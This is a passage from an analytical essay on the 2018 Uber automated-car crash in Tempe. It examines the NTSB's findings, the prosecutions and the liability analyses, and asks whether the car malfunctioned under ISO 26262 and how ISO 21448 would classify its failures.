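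The NTSB was less consistent about Herzberg's own part in the crash. In its detailed finding, it said her decision to cross was "possibly" due to the effects of drugs, and it could not tell whether she had failed to see the car or had expected it to slow down. Its statement of cause leaves out this uncertainty about her decision and simply calls her impaired. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing, but its brickwork formed an X that looked like a pathway. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB described the layout without listing it as a contributing factor.

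In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, did not dispute the cause but criticised more parties. He applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez, because they had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well. He also criticised NHTSA for giving developers and states only advisory guidance. The statement of probable cause does not mention NHTSA, although two of the six recommendations were addressed to it. Landsberg thought that Herzberg bore some responsibility too, and acknowledged that some readers would call this victim-blaming.

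### The prosecutions

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the Uber corporation. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she doubted that Uber had caused the death or thought another element of a crime was missing.

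Polk returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision on other charges and warned that the collision video probably did not show events accurately. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB addressed the same issue in its sight-distance work.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez in late August 2020 (KTAR, *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*). County Attorney Allister Adel presented the case as one of distracted driving. Vasquez pleaded not guilty to one count of negligent homicide (Dungan, 2020, *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death*). Her lawyer, Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the state had not presented the evidence fairly to the grand jury.

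Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, ending the case without a trial. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. NHPR reported that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. The defence argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

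Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, which requires proof that the defendant caused a death, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and a prosecutor need not show that anyone died. The plea therefore established that Vasquez had created a danger but did not establish that she had caused the death, and no jury had to weigh her conduct against Uber's.

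Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability, so no civil court decided who was liable for the crash. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) call this a missed opportunity to test who is liable when such systems cause harm.

### Other ways of counting causes

Ryan and colleagues, safety engineers and a lawyer at the University of York, reanalysed the crash by separating four senses of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the tasks attached to a job. Causal responsibility means having helped bring something about. Legal responsibility includes liability to punishment or damages, and moral responsibility concerns praise and blame. The team drew a diagram of who had which task before the crash, then marked how each task had gone wrong, for example as "late" or "insufficient".

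The table sets their results beside the official ones.

| Factor | Official statement of cause | Criminal outcome | York analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator not watching | Probable cause | Guilty plea to endangerment | Causal, blameworthy and criminally liable |
| Uber's safety management | Contributing | No charge | Causal; no court tested liability |
| Driving system's late warning | Absent | – | Causal, but a machine cannot bear blame or liability |
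| Herzberg's crossing | Contributing | – | Causal, no liability |
| Government oversight | Contributing (Arizona only) | – | Causal (state and federal), no liability |

The York analysis treats the driving system as an actor and lists the system's late warning as a cause of the crash. Because a machine cannot be punished, the legal consequences fell on the person nearest to it. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not fully understand. They still consider Vasquez blameworthy, but they object that other people's shortcomings, including poor risk assessment, had increased the burden on her.

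Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, reasoning that staff worked under heavy pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. That may excuse individual engineers, but it is a weak excuse for Uber, which they treat as a single actor and which could have relieved much of the pressure itself. They also mark each factor as causal or not, without weighing the factors against each other, and leave a richer model of causal contribution to future work.

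In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon deliberately move attention away from the driver and the pedestrian. They first chart everyone who could have helped create the conditions for the collision. They then draw an AcciMap, a diagram that links decisions and events across levels, from government and company down to the street. They count as causes the wider influences that were "necessary for the collision to occur". *Models and methods for collision analysis*, part of a project to develop a road collision investigation branch in the UK, tried eight methods on the Uber crash and recommended the actor map and AcciMap.

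Several factors pass the test of necessity, however. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. The simulations and track tests suggest that Volvo's automatic braking would have done the same, and software that remembered where Herzberg had been might have too. The absence of each therefore counts as a cause, but the test gives no basis for ranking them. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's decisions as contributing factors, but it did not explain this ranking.

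## Did the Uber car malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262?

The NTSB could rank the causes of the crash without deciding whether the Uber car had malfunctioned. ISO 26262 requires that decision first, because the standard defines hazards as arising only from malfunctioning behaviour. The answer depends on what "design intent" means in the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour. The car probably did not malfunction if the phrase means the specification, but it did if the phrase means the purpose behind the specification.

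Uber had no formal duty to settle the question. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which applied at the time, covers only systems in series-production vehicles, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) keeps that limit. ISO 21448, which did not yet exist when Herzberg died, has the same limit. Uber's ADS was a developmental system in a test fleet, so ISO 26262 did not cover it. The car itself was a series-production Volvo, so the standard did cover systems like its AEB, which the ADS switched off.

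The limit to production cars excluded every car meant to drive without a human backup, because all of these were still test cars. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that every production car on public roads still needed a human watching the road or ready to take over. We can therefore use the Tempe crash to examine the definition, but not to judge whether Uber complied with it.

### Specification or purpose

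Schildbach takes design intent to mean the specified behaviour. On this view, functional safety covers hardware or software errors only if they make the system deviate from that behaviour. Whether the specified behaviour is itself safe is a separate matter.

ISO later defined some related terms in a similar way. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines intended functionality as "specified functionality", at the level of the whole vehicle. It defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. A developer who knows that the software cannot predict jaywalkers could count that limit as part of the intended behaviour. But ISO published these definitions four years after the crash and in a companion standard, so they are only indirect evidence of what the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 meant.

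The purpose reading is closer to ordinary usage. The definition of malfunctioning behaviour includes "unintended behavior", and nobody at Uber intended the car to hit a pedestrian. Engineers also tend to think this way when they start a hazard analysis. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guide by Hawkins from the University of York, lists prompts for finding dangerous deviations in an automated car. For the function of selecting relevant objects, one prompt is that the planner fails to select a relevant object. Uber's software failed to select Herzberg for about four seconds. The guide's worked example records this kind of failure as a malfunction in a particular scene. To identify it, an analyst needs to know what the function is for, but does not need to find a broken part.

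The problem with the purpose reading is that "not hitting people" cannot be the car's whole purpose. If someone steps out from behind a van five metres ahead of a car doing 45 mph, the car will hit them however well it works. The purpose therefore has to include a standard for how well the car should avoid people. Without one, every collision with a person would count as a malfunction, and the term would no longer distinguish a defective car from one that could not have avoided the collision. But such a standard would specify nominal performance, which ISO excluded from ISO 26262.

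This matters less in Tempe than it would elsewhere, because we can compare the car's performance with others. An attentive driver would probably have stopped or slowed in time, and tests of Volvo's AEB suggest that the system would have done much better than the car did. Someone who favours the purpose reading can therefore say that the car fell short of what was achievable on that road with those sensors, without claiming that a perfect car never hits anyone.

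### Five design decisions

The two readings give different answers for most of the decisions that contributed to the crash.

| Uber's decision | If design intent is the specification | If design intent is the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard an object's tracking history when its label changes | No malfunction | Malfunction, because tracking is supposed to reveal movement |
| Give pedestrians no crossing goal away from crosswalks | No malfunction | Malfunction, because people do cross there |
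| Withhold braking for one second in an emergency | No malfunction | Unclear, because the delay served one purpose and defeated another |
| Never brake hard only to soften an impact | No malfunction | Malfunction if the purpose includes limiting injury |
| Switch off Volvo's AEB while the ADS drives | No malfunction | Unclear, because the AEB was off and had not failed |

The evidence for the middle column is good but uneven. The NTSB wrote that the system withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design", and the NTSB's technical file uses the phrase "per design". There is little doubt about the delay, the braking limits and the switched-off AEB, since Uber chose them all deliberately.

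The tracking rule is a less certain case. The NTSB describes it as part of the design but gives no reason for it and does not compare the software with a written requirement. If Uber's engineers had wanted the software to keep old positions and a programmer had made a mistake, the car would have malfunctioned even on the specification reading. But nothing in the NTSB's account suggests a coding mistake, and Uber's later fix changed how the software generated possible paths. The rule therefore seems more likely to have been a design choice, though perhaps not a carefully considered one.

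The missing crossing goal is hard to call a departure from specification, because no written rule required one. The design could still predict a crossing for someone it recognised as a pedestrian, so any such departure in Tempe would probably be found in the recognition step.

The right-hand column is less clear because a part of a system can have a purpose that conflicts with the purpose of the whole. The braking delay was well suited to guarding against false alarms. Uber relied on the operator, whom the NTSB calls the "primary countermeasure", to handle real emergencies. Uber could reasonably argue that the operator and the software were together supposed to avoid hitting people, and that the operator failed to do their part. This argument accepts the purpose reading but attributes the departure to a person. That departure is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, which defines malfunctioning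 behaviour only for the item, meaning the technical system.

### Can a bad requirement be a fault?

Even without the purpose reading, ISO 26262 may already cover the Tempe crash, because ISO counts design and specification problems among systematic faults. Schildbach likewise traces most software errors to coding bugs or erroneous requirements, and Hawkins includes systematic errors in specification and design among the sources of hazardous deviation.

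The argument that the car malfunctioned starts from a top-level safety requirement, for example that the car must avoid hitting pedestrians wherever it reasonably can. Engineers turn this into more detailed requirements for tracking, prediction and braking. A tracking rule that hides a person walking steadily across a lit road does not satisfy the top-level requirement, so it is a design error, which is a systematic fault. When the fault stops the car from braking for the person, the car has lost the ability to perform a function as required. This loss is a failure, and therefore malfunctioning behaviour.

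This argument works well for the tracking rule. All of Uber's 2017 XC90 test cars were running the same system, so any of them could have lost track of a pedestrian in the same way, as expected of a systematic fault. The argument also works for the missing crossing goal, which Uber could have noticed from its own operator training on jaywalkers. Hawkins thinks the hazard-analysis techniques suggested in ISO 26262, such as brainstorming and checklists, are poorly suited to the variety of situations that an automated car meets. That is a fair excuse for missing a rare situation, but pedestrians often cross city streets between crosswalks.

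The argument is weaker for the braking delay and the rule against softening an impact. Uber made both decisions knowing what they gave up. They may have been bad trade-offs, but a deliberate trade-off is harder to call an error in deriving one requirement from another.

ISO partly concedes the defender's point in the introduction to ISO 21448, which says that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies (gaps in a specification and limits of technical capability) as systematic faults. But ISO adds that these insufficiencies need different countermeasures, because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it.

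*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the V-shaped development process behind ISO 26262. Engineers refine safety goals into functional, technical and finally software requirements down one side of the V, then test their way back up the other. At each step down, they verify the new requirements against those of the previous step. This reveals mistakes made partway down, but not mistakes in the vehicle-level specification, because there are no higher-level requirements to check it against.

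Whether Uber's crosswalk rule was a systematic fault could then depend on where in Uber's specifications it was introduced. If the vehicle-level specification called for predicting the paths of all pedestrians, and an engineer working at a lower level of the design narrowed this to pedestrians near crosswalks, verification could expose the rule as a fault. If the vehicle-level specification itself included the restriction, the rule would be part of the intended functionality, which ISO 26262 assumes to be safe. The code and the danger to Herzberg would be the same in both cases.

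This seems a more serious objection to the defence than the complaint that it stretches the word "fault". A defender can reply, surely rightly, that Uber should have written a better top-level requirement, but nobody can derive one from the definition of a hazard. Someone first has to decide that the car ought to handle people crossing away from crosswalks, and by then they have already recognised the danger without using the idea of malfunction.

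### A wrong label with no rule behind it

People at Uber made the five decisions in the table, but they probably did not decide how the software would label Herzberg. The NTSB does not explain how Uber's classifier worked, but it notes that ADS development relies on machine learning, in which a program is trained on examples instead of following a programmer's rules. If Uber's classifier was of this kind, nobody had specified that a figure walking beside a bicycle at night counts as a pedestrian, so the label "bicycle" broke no stated rule.

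Six months before the crash, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) had already pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard assumes engineers can fully specify how each component should behave. A set of training examples cannot replace such a specification, because it is always incomplete and often lacks rare, dangerous cases. Training does not count as verification either, because it only fits the model to those examples.

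They also suspect that some functions are "inherently unspecifiable". A complete written rule for recognising a pedestrian may not exist, because people also learn such categories partly from examples. Engineers can write partial rules, such as the paper's suggestion that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule would help software reject some false detections but not help it find a person.

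Salay and colleagues nevertheless thought that faults in learned components could fit within ISO 26262. An engineer can still require a component to "identify pedestrians" and trace that requirement to a hazard. Flaws in the training data, the network's structure or the learning algorithm count as faults. They cause an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most ordinary software fails. On this view, classifying Herzberg as a bicycle was a failure, and a gap in the training data might have been the fault that caused it.

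But that view is difficult to apply to a single wrong label because, as the same paper notes, a learned model nearly always has some error rate. Suppose a developer approves a classifier that mislabels two pedestrians in every hundred. When it mislabels one on the road, it may still be performing as well as the developer accepted. Counting every wrong label as a malfunction would mean that the developer approved a component that malfunctions routinely, but excluding errors within the accepted rate would mean that a fatal mistake may not count as a malfunction. A change in the rate would clearly depart from the specification, but one crash provides very little evidence about the rate.

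ISO 26262's definition of an error partly answers the question of whether the Uber car malfunctioned. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) quotes the standard as defining an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". A computed value that differs from the true one is therefore an error even if there is no specification. The label "bicycle" was an error because Herzberg was a pedestrian.

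But Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that only perception can be compared with a true answer. At the moment of prediction, several futures are still possible, and the software makes a prediction error if it leaves out a likely one. Uber's software left out the possibility that Herzberg would keep walking. That looks like an error by this test, though calling it one requires a judgement about what was likely. Planning is compared with a desired policy. Uber's planner withheld braking because that was Uber's policy, so by this test it made no error, and the two readings of design intent again give different answers.

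Their paper also explains why a wrong label does not by itself amount to a failure of the car. A momentary missed detection may do no harm if the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards, so the risk depends on how long the errors last and how they are distributed over time. In Tempe, the software never found the right label in 5.6 seconds of tracking, and Uber's limits on braking then prevented the car from compensating for the delay. The labels and the braking rules were dangerous in combination, so it is awkward to judge separately whether each was a malfunction.

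Even if everyone agreed to call a wrong label a systematic fault, engineers would struggle to find such faults with the standard's methods. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 would still work for learned components. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four integrity levels.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
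| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has both problems, a combination the researchers did not score. The percentages measure the share of methods that apply, not how many dangerous faults would go undetected, and they depend on the researchers' own judgement of each method. Still, losing half the methods matters under any reasonable weighting.

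Later authors have mostly stopped trying to fit these problems into ISO 26262 alone. Czarnecki, a co-author of both Waterloo papers, wrote with Kuwajima in 2023 that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both deal with the insufficiencies of components, but that ISO 26262 does not cover those of AI components well enough. ISO's overview assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, likewise write that ISO 26262 was not designed for the performance limits of AI. They recommend using it together with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer ISO document on AI in road vehicles. This is a sensible way to decide which standard an engineer should consult, but it does not settle whether a wrong label is a malfunction.

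### Rating two ways to brake badly

In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues recommended expanding the definition of a hazard to include harm from complex interactions between humans and vehicles in which nothing malfunctions. They proposed this because of human behavior rather than classifiers, and had in mind the kind of complacency that the NTSB later found in Tempe. ISO 26262 already asks engineers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but they thought this requirement might be too simple, since automation can also erode a driver's skills.

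The result of a hazard analysis can change considerably depending on how much the analysis relies on the human. The table shows illustrative scores, not Uber's own, for two opposite errors: braking hard for no reason and failing to brake for a pedestrian.

| Behaviour | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted hard braking with a car close behind | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
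| Missed braking, if the operator can easily intervene | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Missed braking, if the operator can normally intervene | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Missed braking, if nobody can be relied on to intervene | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Unwanted hard braking is about as clear an example of malfunctioning behaviour as an automated car can produce, because neither its specification nor its purpose requires an emergency stop on an empty road. The score of B may be a little low, since Abbaspour and colleagues rate some kinds of unintended braking at C and some unwanted deceleration at D.

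According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 has an example in which an AEB system brakes after a false detection, and ISO treats this as hazardous behaviour under that standard too. In the example, the risk is acceptable if such braking is no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. Unwanted braking is therefore not always a malfunction, but it is a recognised hazard whichever standard applies.

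Uber's one-second delay reduced this hazard but made missed or late braking more likely. On the specification reading, though, missed braking that results from the delay is not a malfunction, so it is not a hazard under ISO 26262. An engineer who applied the definition literally would have no place to record this added risk, and the delay would look like a pure safety improvement.

Careful engineers would treat both failing to brake and braking unnecessarily as hazards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) derives a safety goal from each, with a required integrity anywhere from ordinary quality management to ASIL D. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also list both missing braking and excessive braking as hazardous behaviours of an automated speed control. If both are hazards, the delay is a trade-off that someone has to justify with evidence about how often each error occurs and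 how severe the consequences are.

The rating for missed braking then depends on controllability, which the vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, who can include people outside the vehicle. So in principle, Herzberg's chance of getting out of the way counts. The car's video shows her looking towards it about one second before impact, which left her very little time.

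A controllability score of 1 looks too low for one person supervising a mostly reliable car for hours. Uber could have argued for it because an attentive operator would probably have had time to stop. But controllability depends on what people can be expected to do, and the NTSB's findings on complacency make constant attention a poor assumption. A score of 2 is defensible, but 3 is safer.

The difference between B and D would have affected the design. In the table of error-handling methods that Salay and colleagues reproduce, ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy in software at ASIL D, recommends it at C, and makes no recommendation for or against it at B. Volvo's AEB had its own sensors and could brake without Uber's system, so it could have done a similar job, although it was not built as a redundant channel for Uber's software. An engineer who rated missed braking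 at D would have had a strong reason to keep the AEB running or replace it with an equivalent, while one who trusted the operator and rated it B could have switched the AEB off without going against the redundancy recommendation.

Trust in the driver can lower a rating even further. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a Level 2 hands-off driving function that might switch itself on in unsuitable conditions. They classed the hazard as ordinary quality management, with no ASIL, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their parallel analysis under ISO 21448 found a real hazard, with severity and controllability both at 2. With those scores, the ISO 26262 table gives ordinary quality management only if exposure is 1 or 2. An exposure of 3 would give ASIL A, and 4 would give ASIL B. The driver's responsibility alone does not justify the lower rating, because a driver who is responsible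 for the car may still be unable to react in time.

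## How does ISO 21448 classify the Tempe crash?

ISO 21448 covers cars that create danger while working as specified, so an engineer can use it to describe the Tempe crash without first deciding whether anything malfunctioned. In its terms, Uber's automated driving system had functional insufficiencies, Herzberg's crossing activated them, and the car kept going towards her. The operator's inattention explains only why nobody corrected the car. This account fits the software's errors well but Uber's braking delay less well, and it leaves out most of the company failings the NTSB found.

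### Work that began before the crash

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for a second standard became clear while ISO was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. Engineers saw that a component's limits could violate a safety goal even when nothing in the car had failed. A working group on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) followed. In April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg died, Schildbach described the new standard as under way.

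The crash became part of the case for ISO 21448. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, quotes Riccardo Mariani, Intel's chief functional safety technologist, who mentioned the "Uber accident and other events" when explaining why ISO 26262 was not enough. His comment does not show that the crash prompted ISO 21448 or changed its text.

ISO (2019) published a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in January 2019. It was mainly for emergency braking and Level 1 and 2 driver assistance, and ISO warned that higher levels might need more measures. The full standard, published in June 2022, extended the scope to all levels of automation, though only in series-production vehicles. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO still lists the 2022 scope for it.

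### From "malfunctioning" to "hazardous"

Under ISO 26262, a hazard can arise only from a malfunction. ISO 21448 instead defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" (ISO, 2022). ISO says it changed the older definition by replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level", and by removing a note that limited the definition to the scope of ISO 26262.

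Both replacements affect how the Tempe crash is classified. An investigator has to know what an item's designers intended before saying that it malfunctioned, but a bystander on Mill Avenue could have seen that the car was driving towards a person at 44 mph without braking.

The new wording dates only from 2022. The preliminary 2019 version did not define a hazard and adopted the vocabulary of ISO 26262. One of its notes described a hazard as "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Read literally, that description excluded the hazards the document covered, which arise without a malfunction. Readers surely understood what it meant, but ISO later reworked the definitions, partly to clarify how hazards arise.

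Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that the 2022 definition of a hazard depends on "hazardous behaviour", a term ISO never defines. They propose defining it as a concrete action of the vehicle, visible from outside as movement, that leads to at least one hazard. This helps an engineer know where to look, but it is circular when combined with ISO's definition, since a hazard is then whatever comes from behaviour that leads to hazards.

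Under ISO 21448, a developer may set physical parameters that determine when a behaviour counts as hazardous, such as a minimum distance from a pedestrian at a given speed (my example, not ISO's). This makes the term usable but leaves the threshold to the developer. The choice of threshold hardly matters for the Tempe crash, where any sensible one would give the same answer, but it would matter for a near miss.

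### The causal chain

ISO gives the example of an AEB system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition. They activate a functional insufficiency, here the system's poor accuracy in telling signs from vehicles. One part of the system then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives as examples of output insufficiencies ghost objects like this one, missed objects and wrongly predicted paths.

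The wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour if it makes the car brake hard on a clear road. The hazard is the potential for injury that the braking creates. If another car is close behind, the hazard becomes part of a hazardous event, and harm follows if nobody avoids the collision.

There are two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as a sensor's maximum range.

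Misuse can enter the causal chain at two points. If a driver switches on a highway function in town and the car then misses a stop sign, the driver has helped cause the hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 calls this direct misuse and treats it as a possible triggering condition. Falling asleep while a hands-free Level 2 system steers is indirect misuse, because it doesn't cause a system error but leaves the driver unable to correct one. Indirect misuse sits on a separate branch, which has its own functional insufficiency if the car should have prevented or noticed the misuse and did not.

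The 2019 definition of SOTIF named functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse as sources of hazards. ISO removed misuse from the definition in 2022. In the current model, people's inability to control a hazardous event is "a contributing factor to the occurrence of harm, but not its source".

### Tempe in the standard's terms

No one appears to have published a classification of the crash under ISO 21448, and the NTSB finished its report more than two years before the current definitions came out. The table applies those definitions to the facts in the NTSB's report and is not an official finding.

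| Term in ISO 21448 | In Tempe |
| --- | --- |
| Triggering condition | A person pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk |
| Insufficiency of specification | The software has no crossing goal for such a person and discards tracking history when a label changes |
| Performance insufficiency | The software cannot settle on a label and never chooses "pedestrian" |
| Output insufficiency | Wrong labels, then predicted paths that stay still or follow the left lane |
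| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps going at about 44 mph without braking for the person |
| Hazardous event | It does so as Herzberg walks into its lane |
| Indirect misuse | The operator looks down instead of watching the road |
| Insufficiency in handling misuse | Nothing in the car detects the inattention and responds to it |
| Harm | Herzberg's death |

The missing crossing goal closely resembles ISO's uncommon road sign, because Uber had not designed the software to predict an ordinary event. But the crosswalk rule applied to objects labelled "pedestrian", and the software never gave Herzberg that label. An engineer should therefore describe the insufficiency more broadly, as the lack of a crossing goal for any of the labels Herzberg received.

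ISO 21448 has an advantage over ISO 26262 in classifying the rule that discarded the tracking history. Under ISO 26262, whether the rule is a systematic fault may depend on which level of the specification introduced it. The level doesn't matter under ISO 21448, which covers gaps both in the specification of the whole vehicle and in the requirements for its parts, including derived requirements that a company does not call a specification. However, if a programmer had departed from a written requirement by mistake, that would be a fault under ISO 26262, which ISO 21448 excludes.

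The unstable labels and the discarded history were dangerous mainly in combination. If the system had kept Herzberg's earlier positions, they would have shown that she was moving, however it labelled her. It would also have kept that history if its label had been correct and stable. ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning one that leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in other parts. An engineer who examined the classifier and the tracker separately could have judged each one acceptable.

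Herzberg's crossing both triggered the software's errors and put her in danger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate these roles by asking whether a condition affects the system's input and whether it helps turn the car's behaviour into harm. Her presence in the lane did both. The bicycle probably mattered mostly to the input, while the dry road's grip affected only how quickly the car could stop. "Triggering condition" is a more neutral term than "contributing factor", which the NTSB used for her crossing, because it applies equally to a pedestrian and a road sign.

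The operator's inattention seems best classified as misuse, and it largely matches ISO's example of indirect misuse. A defender of Uber could argue that it was feature abuse, which ISO 21448 does not cover, because streaming a television show while supervising a test car comes fairly close to "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". But the notes to ISO's definition of misuse exclude only altering the system or using it to cause harm, and the standard's introduction mentions a driver's lack of attention at Level 2 as something to consider. Uber had also already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so it could hardly call the behaviour unforeseeable.

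ISO notes that harm involving indirect misuse typically requires two functional insufficiencies. In its example, a Level 2 car follows a wrong path, and a separate triggering condition keeps the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Uber's car had a camera pointed at the operator, but it only recorded. No triggering condition was needed for it to miss the operator's inattention, because Uber had not set it up to detect inattention during the drive. This was an insufficiency of specification, which Uber addressed by installing another camera after the crash.

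ISO 21448's classification almost reverses the NTSB's order of causes. Under the standard, the source of the harm is a hazard created by the car's behaviour, and the operator's inattention, which the NTSB named as the probable cause, is only a contributing factor. The two accounts are compatible because the NTSB was looking for changes that would prevent future crashes, while ISO was classifying hazards for engineers. But the NTSB's statement of cause omits the software's errors, so an engineer who started from it alone would have no reason to examine the tracking software.

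### Braking that Uber chose to withhold

The one-second braking delay also counts as an insufficiency of specification, because Uber specified it and it contributed to the car's failure to brake. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give inadequate braking in a given scenario as an example of a vehicle-level insufficiency, and Uber's limits on deceleration and jerk also fit that description. The delay counts even though Uber knew about it, because ISO states that an insufficiency may be known or unknown.

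The delay is hard to classify because it also looks like a safety measure. ISO's measures for improving SOTIF include restricting a function and handing authority to a person, and Uber did something close to both to guard against false detections. "Insufficiency" suggests something that Uber's engineers overlooked or could not achieve, so it is an odd name for a decision that reduced one hazard while adding to another.

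Still, ISO 21448 lets an engineer record both unwanted braking and missed braking as hazardous behaviours, which a literal reading of ISO 26262 does not. The developer has to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre based on traffic statistics. The NTSB's finding that Uber's risk assessment was inadequate suggests that the company never made this comparison properly.

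Limiting what a car can do is sound practice in some systems. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, gives the example of lane keeping. A driver could not control a sudden extreme steering movement even with hands on the wheel, so engineers cap the steering force and leave the driver to correct milder errors. They might then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, a rate that a company can check in road tests. The framework rules out this division of labour for Level 3 and above, because the driver is only a limited fallback. Uber used much the same division in a car it was developing to drive itself, and relied on an operator whom it rarely checked.

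Trusting the operator would also have reduced the required analysis less under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262. Under ISO 26262, a low controllability score can mean that a hazard needs only ordinary quality management. In the ISO 21448 process, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, engineers have to look for a hazard's causes if its severity and controllability scores are both above zero. Even if Uber had given missed braking an optimistic controllability score of 1, it would still have had to investigate why the car might not brake.

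### The company outside the chain

The causal chain consists of conditions on the road, weaknesses in the vehicle's systems and actions by users, so it excludes most of the NTSB's findings about Uber's management. BTW Media's list of what Uber could have changed before the crash includes staffing, training, video review and the prediction software, and of these only the software is clearly part of the vehicle. When Uber removed the second operator, it neither left a gap in the car's specification nor misused the car.

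An engineer could try to widen the system's boundary, since ISO 21448 includes communication with a back office if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. That would cover a supervisor who watched the operator live and could stop the car. Uber's occasional reviews of recordings are harder to include.

The standard covers management more directly through the work it requires of developers. In 2022, ISO added a clause on monitoring for problems during operation and resolving them. Such a process should pick up information like Uber's discovery that 18 operators had broken rules. But the clause addresses the period after end users have the function, and Uber had only test operators. Even where the clause applies, a management failure would appear as work the company had not done, not as a cause in the chain. The diagram of responsibilities by Ryan and colleagues can show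 such a failure as a cause because it includes tasks for the company and the regulators.

### Recognising an insufficiency before a crash

ISO notes that functional insufficiencies lead "by definition" to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse. To identify one in a rule about crosswalks, someone therefore has to show that the rule contributes to dangerous behaviour, which can't be done just by reading it. This is easy after a fatal crash, because investigators can work back from the impact and apply the term to whatever they find. The malfunction test has the advantage that engineers can compare a car with its specification before anyone is hurt.

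ISO 21448 calls a suspected weakness whose effect nobody has yet established a "potential functional insufficiency". Developers are supposed to search for these weaknesses and for the conditions that might activate them. Uber could easily have listed the missing crossing goal for jaywalkers, since its operator training covered them. The rule that discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed would have been harder to identify as a weakness. It did little damage while labels stayed stable, so an engineer would have had to consider it together with an unusual pedestrian and a classifier that kept changing its label.

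Graubohm and colleagues carried out such a search for a Level 4 car using system-theoretic process analysis, a method that traces unsafe commands through a system's controls. They started from one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and found two ways the car might create it. One was failing to brake to a stop for a pedestrian in its lane, which is essentially what happened in Tempe. They then identified 14 unsafe control actions and looked for conditions that could trigger them.

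The analysis is only modest evidence that the method predicts crashes, because it came after the Tempe crash and began with a well-known danger. Graubohm and colleagues also warn that analysts who forget a hazardous behaviour at the start will miss the commands that could cause it, and think ISO's worked example could miss many triggering conditions because it considers only known weaknesses.

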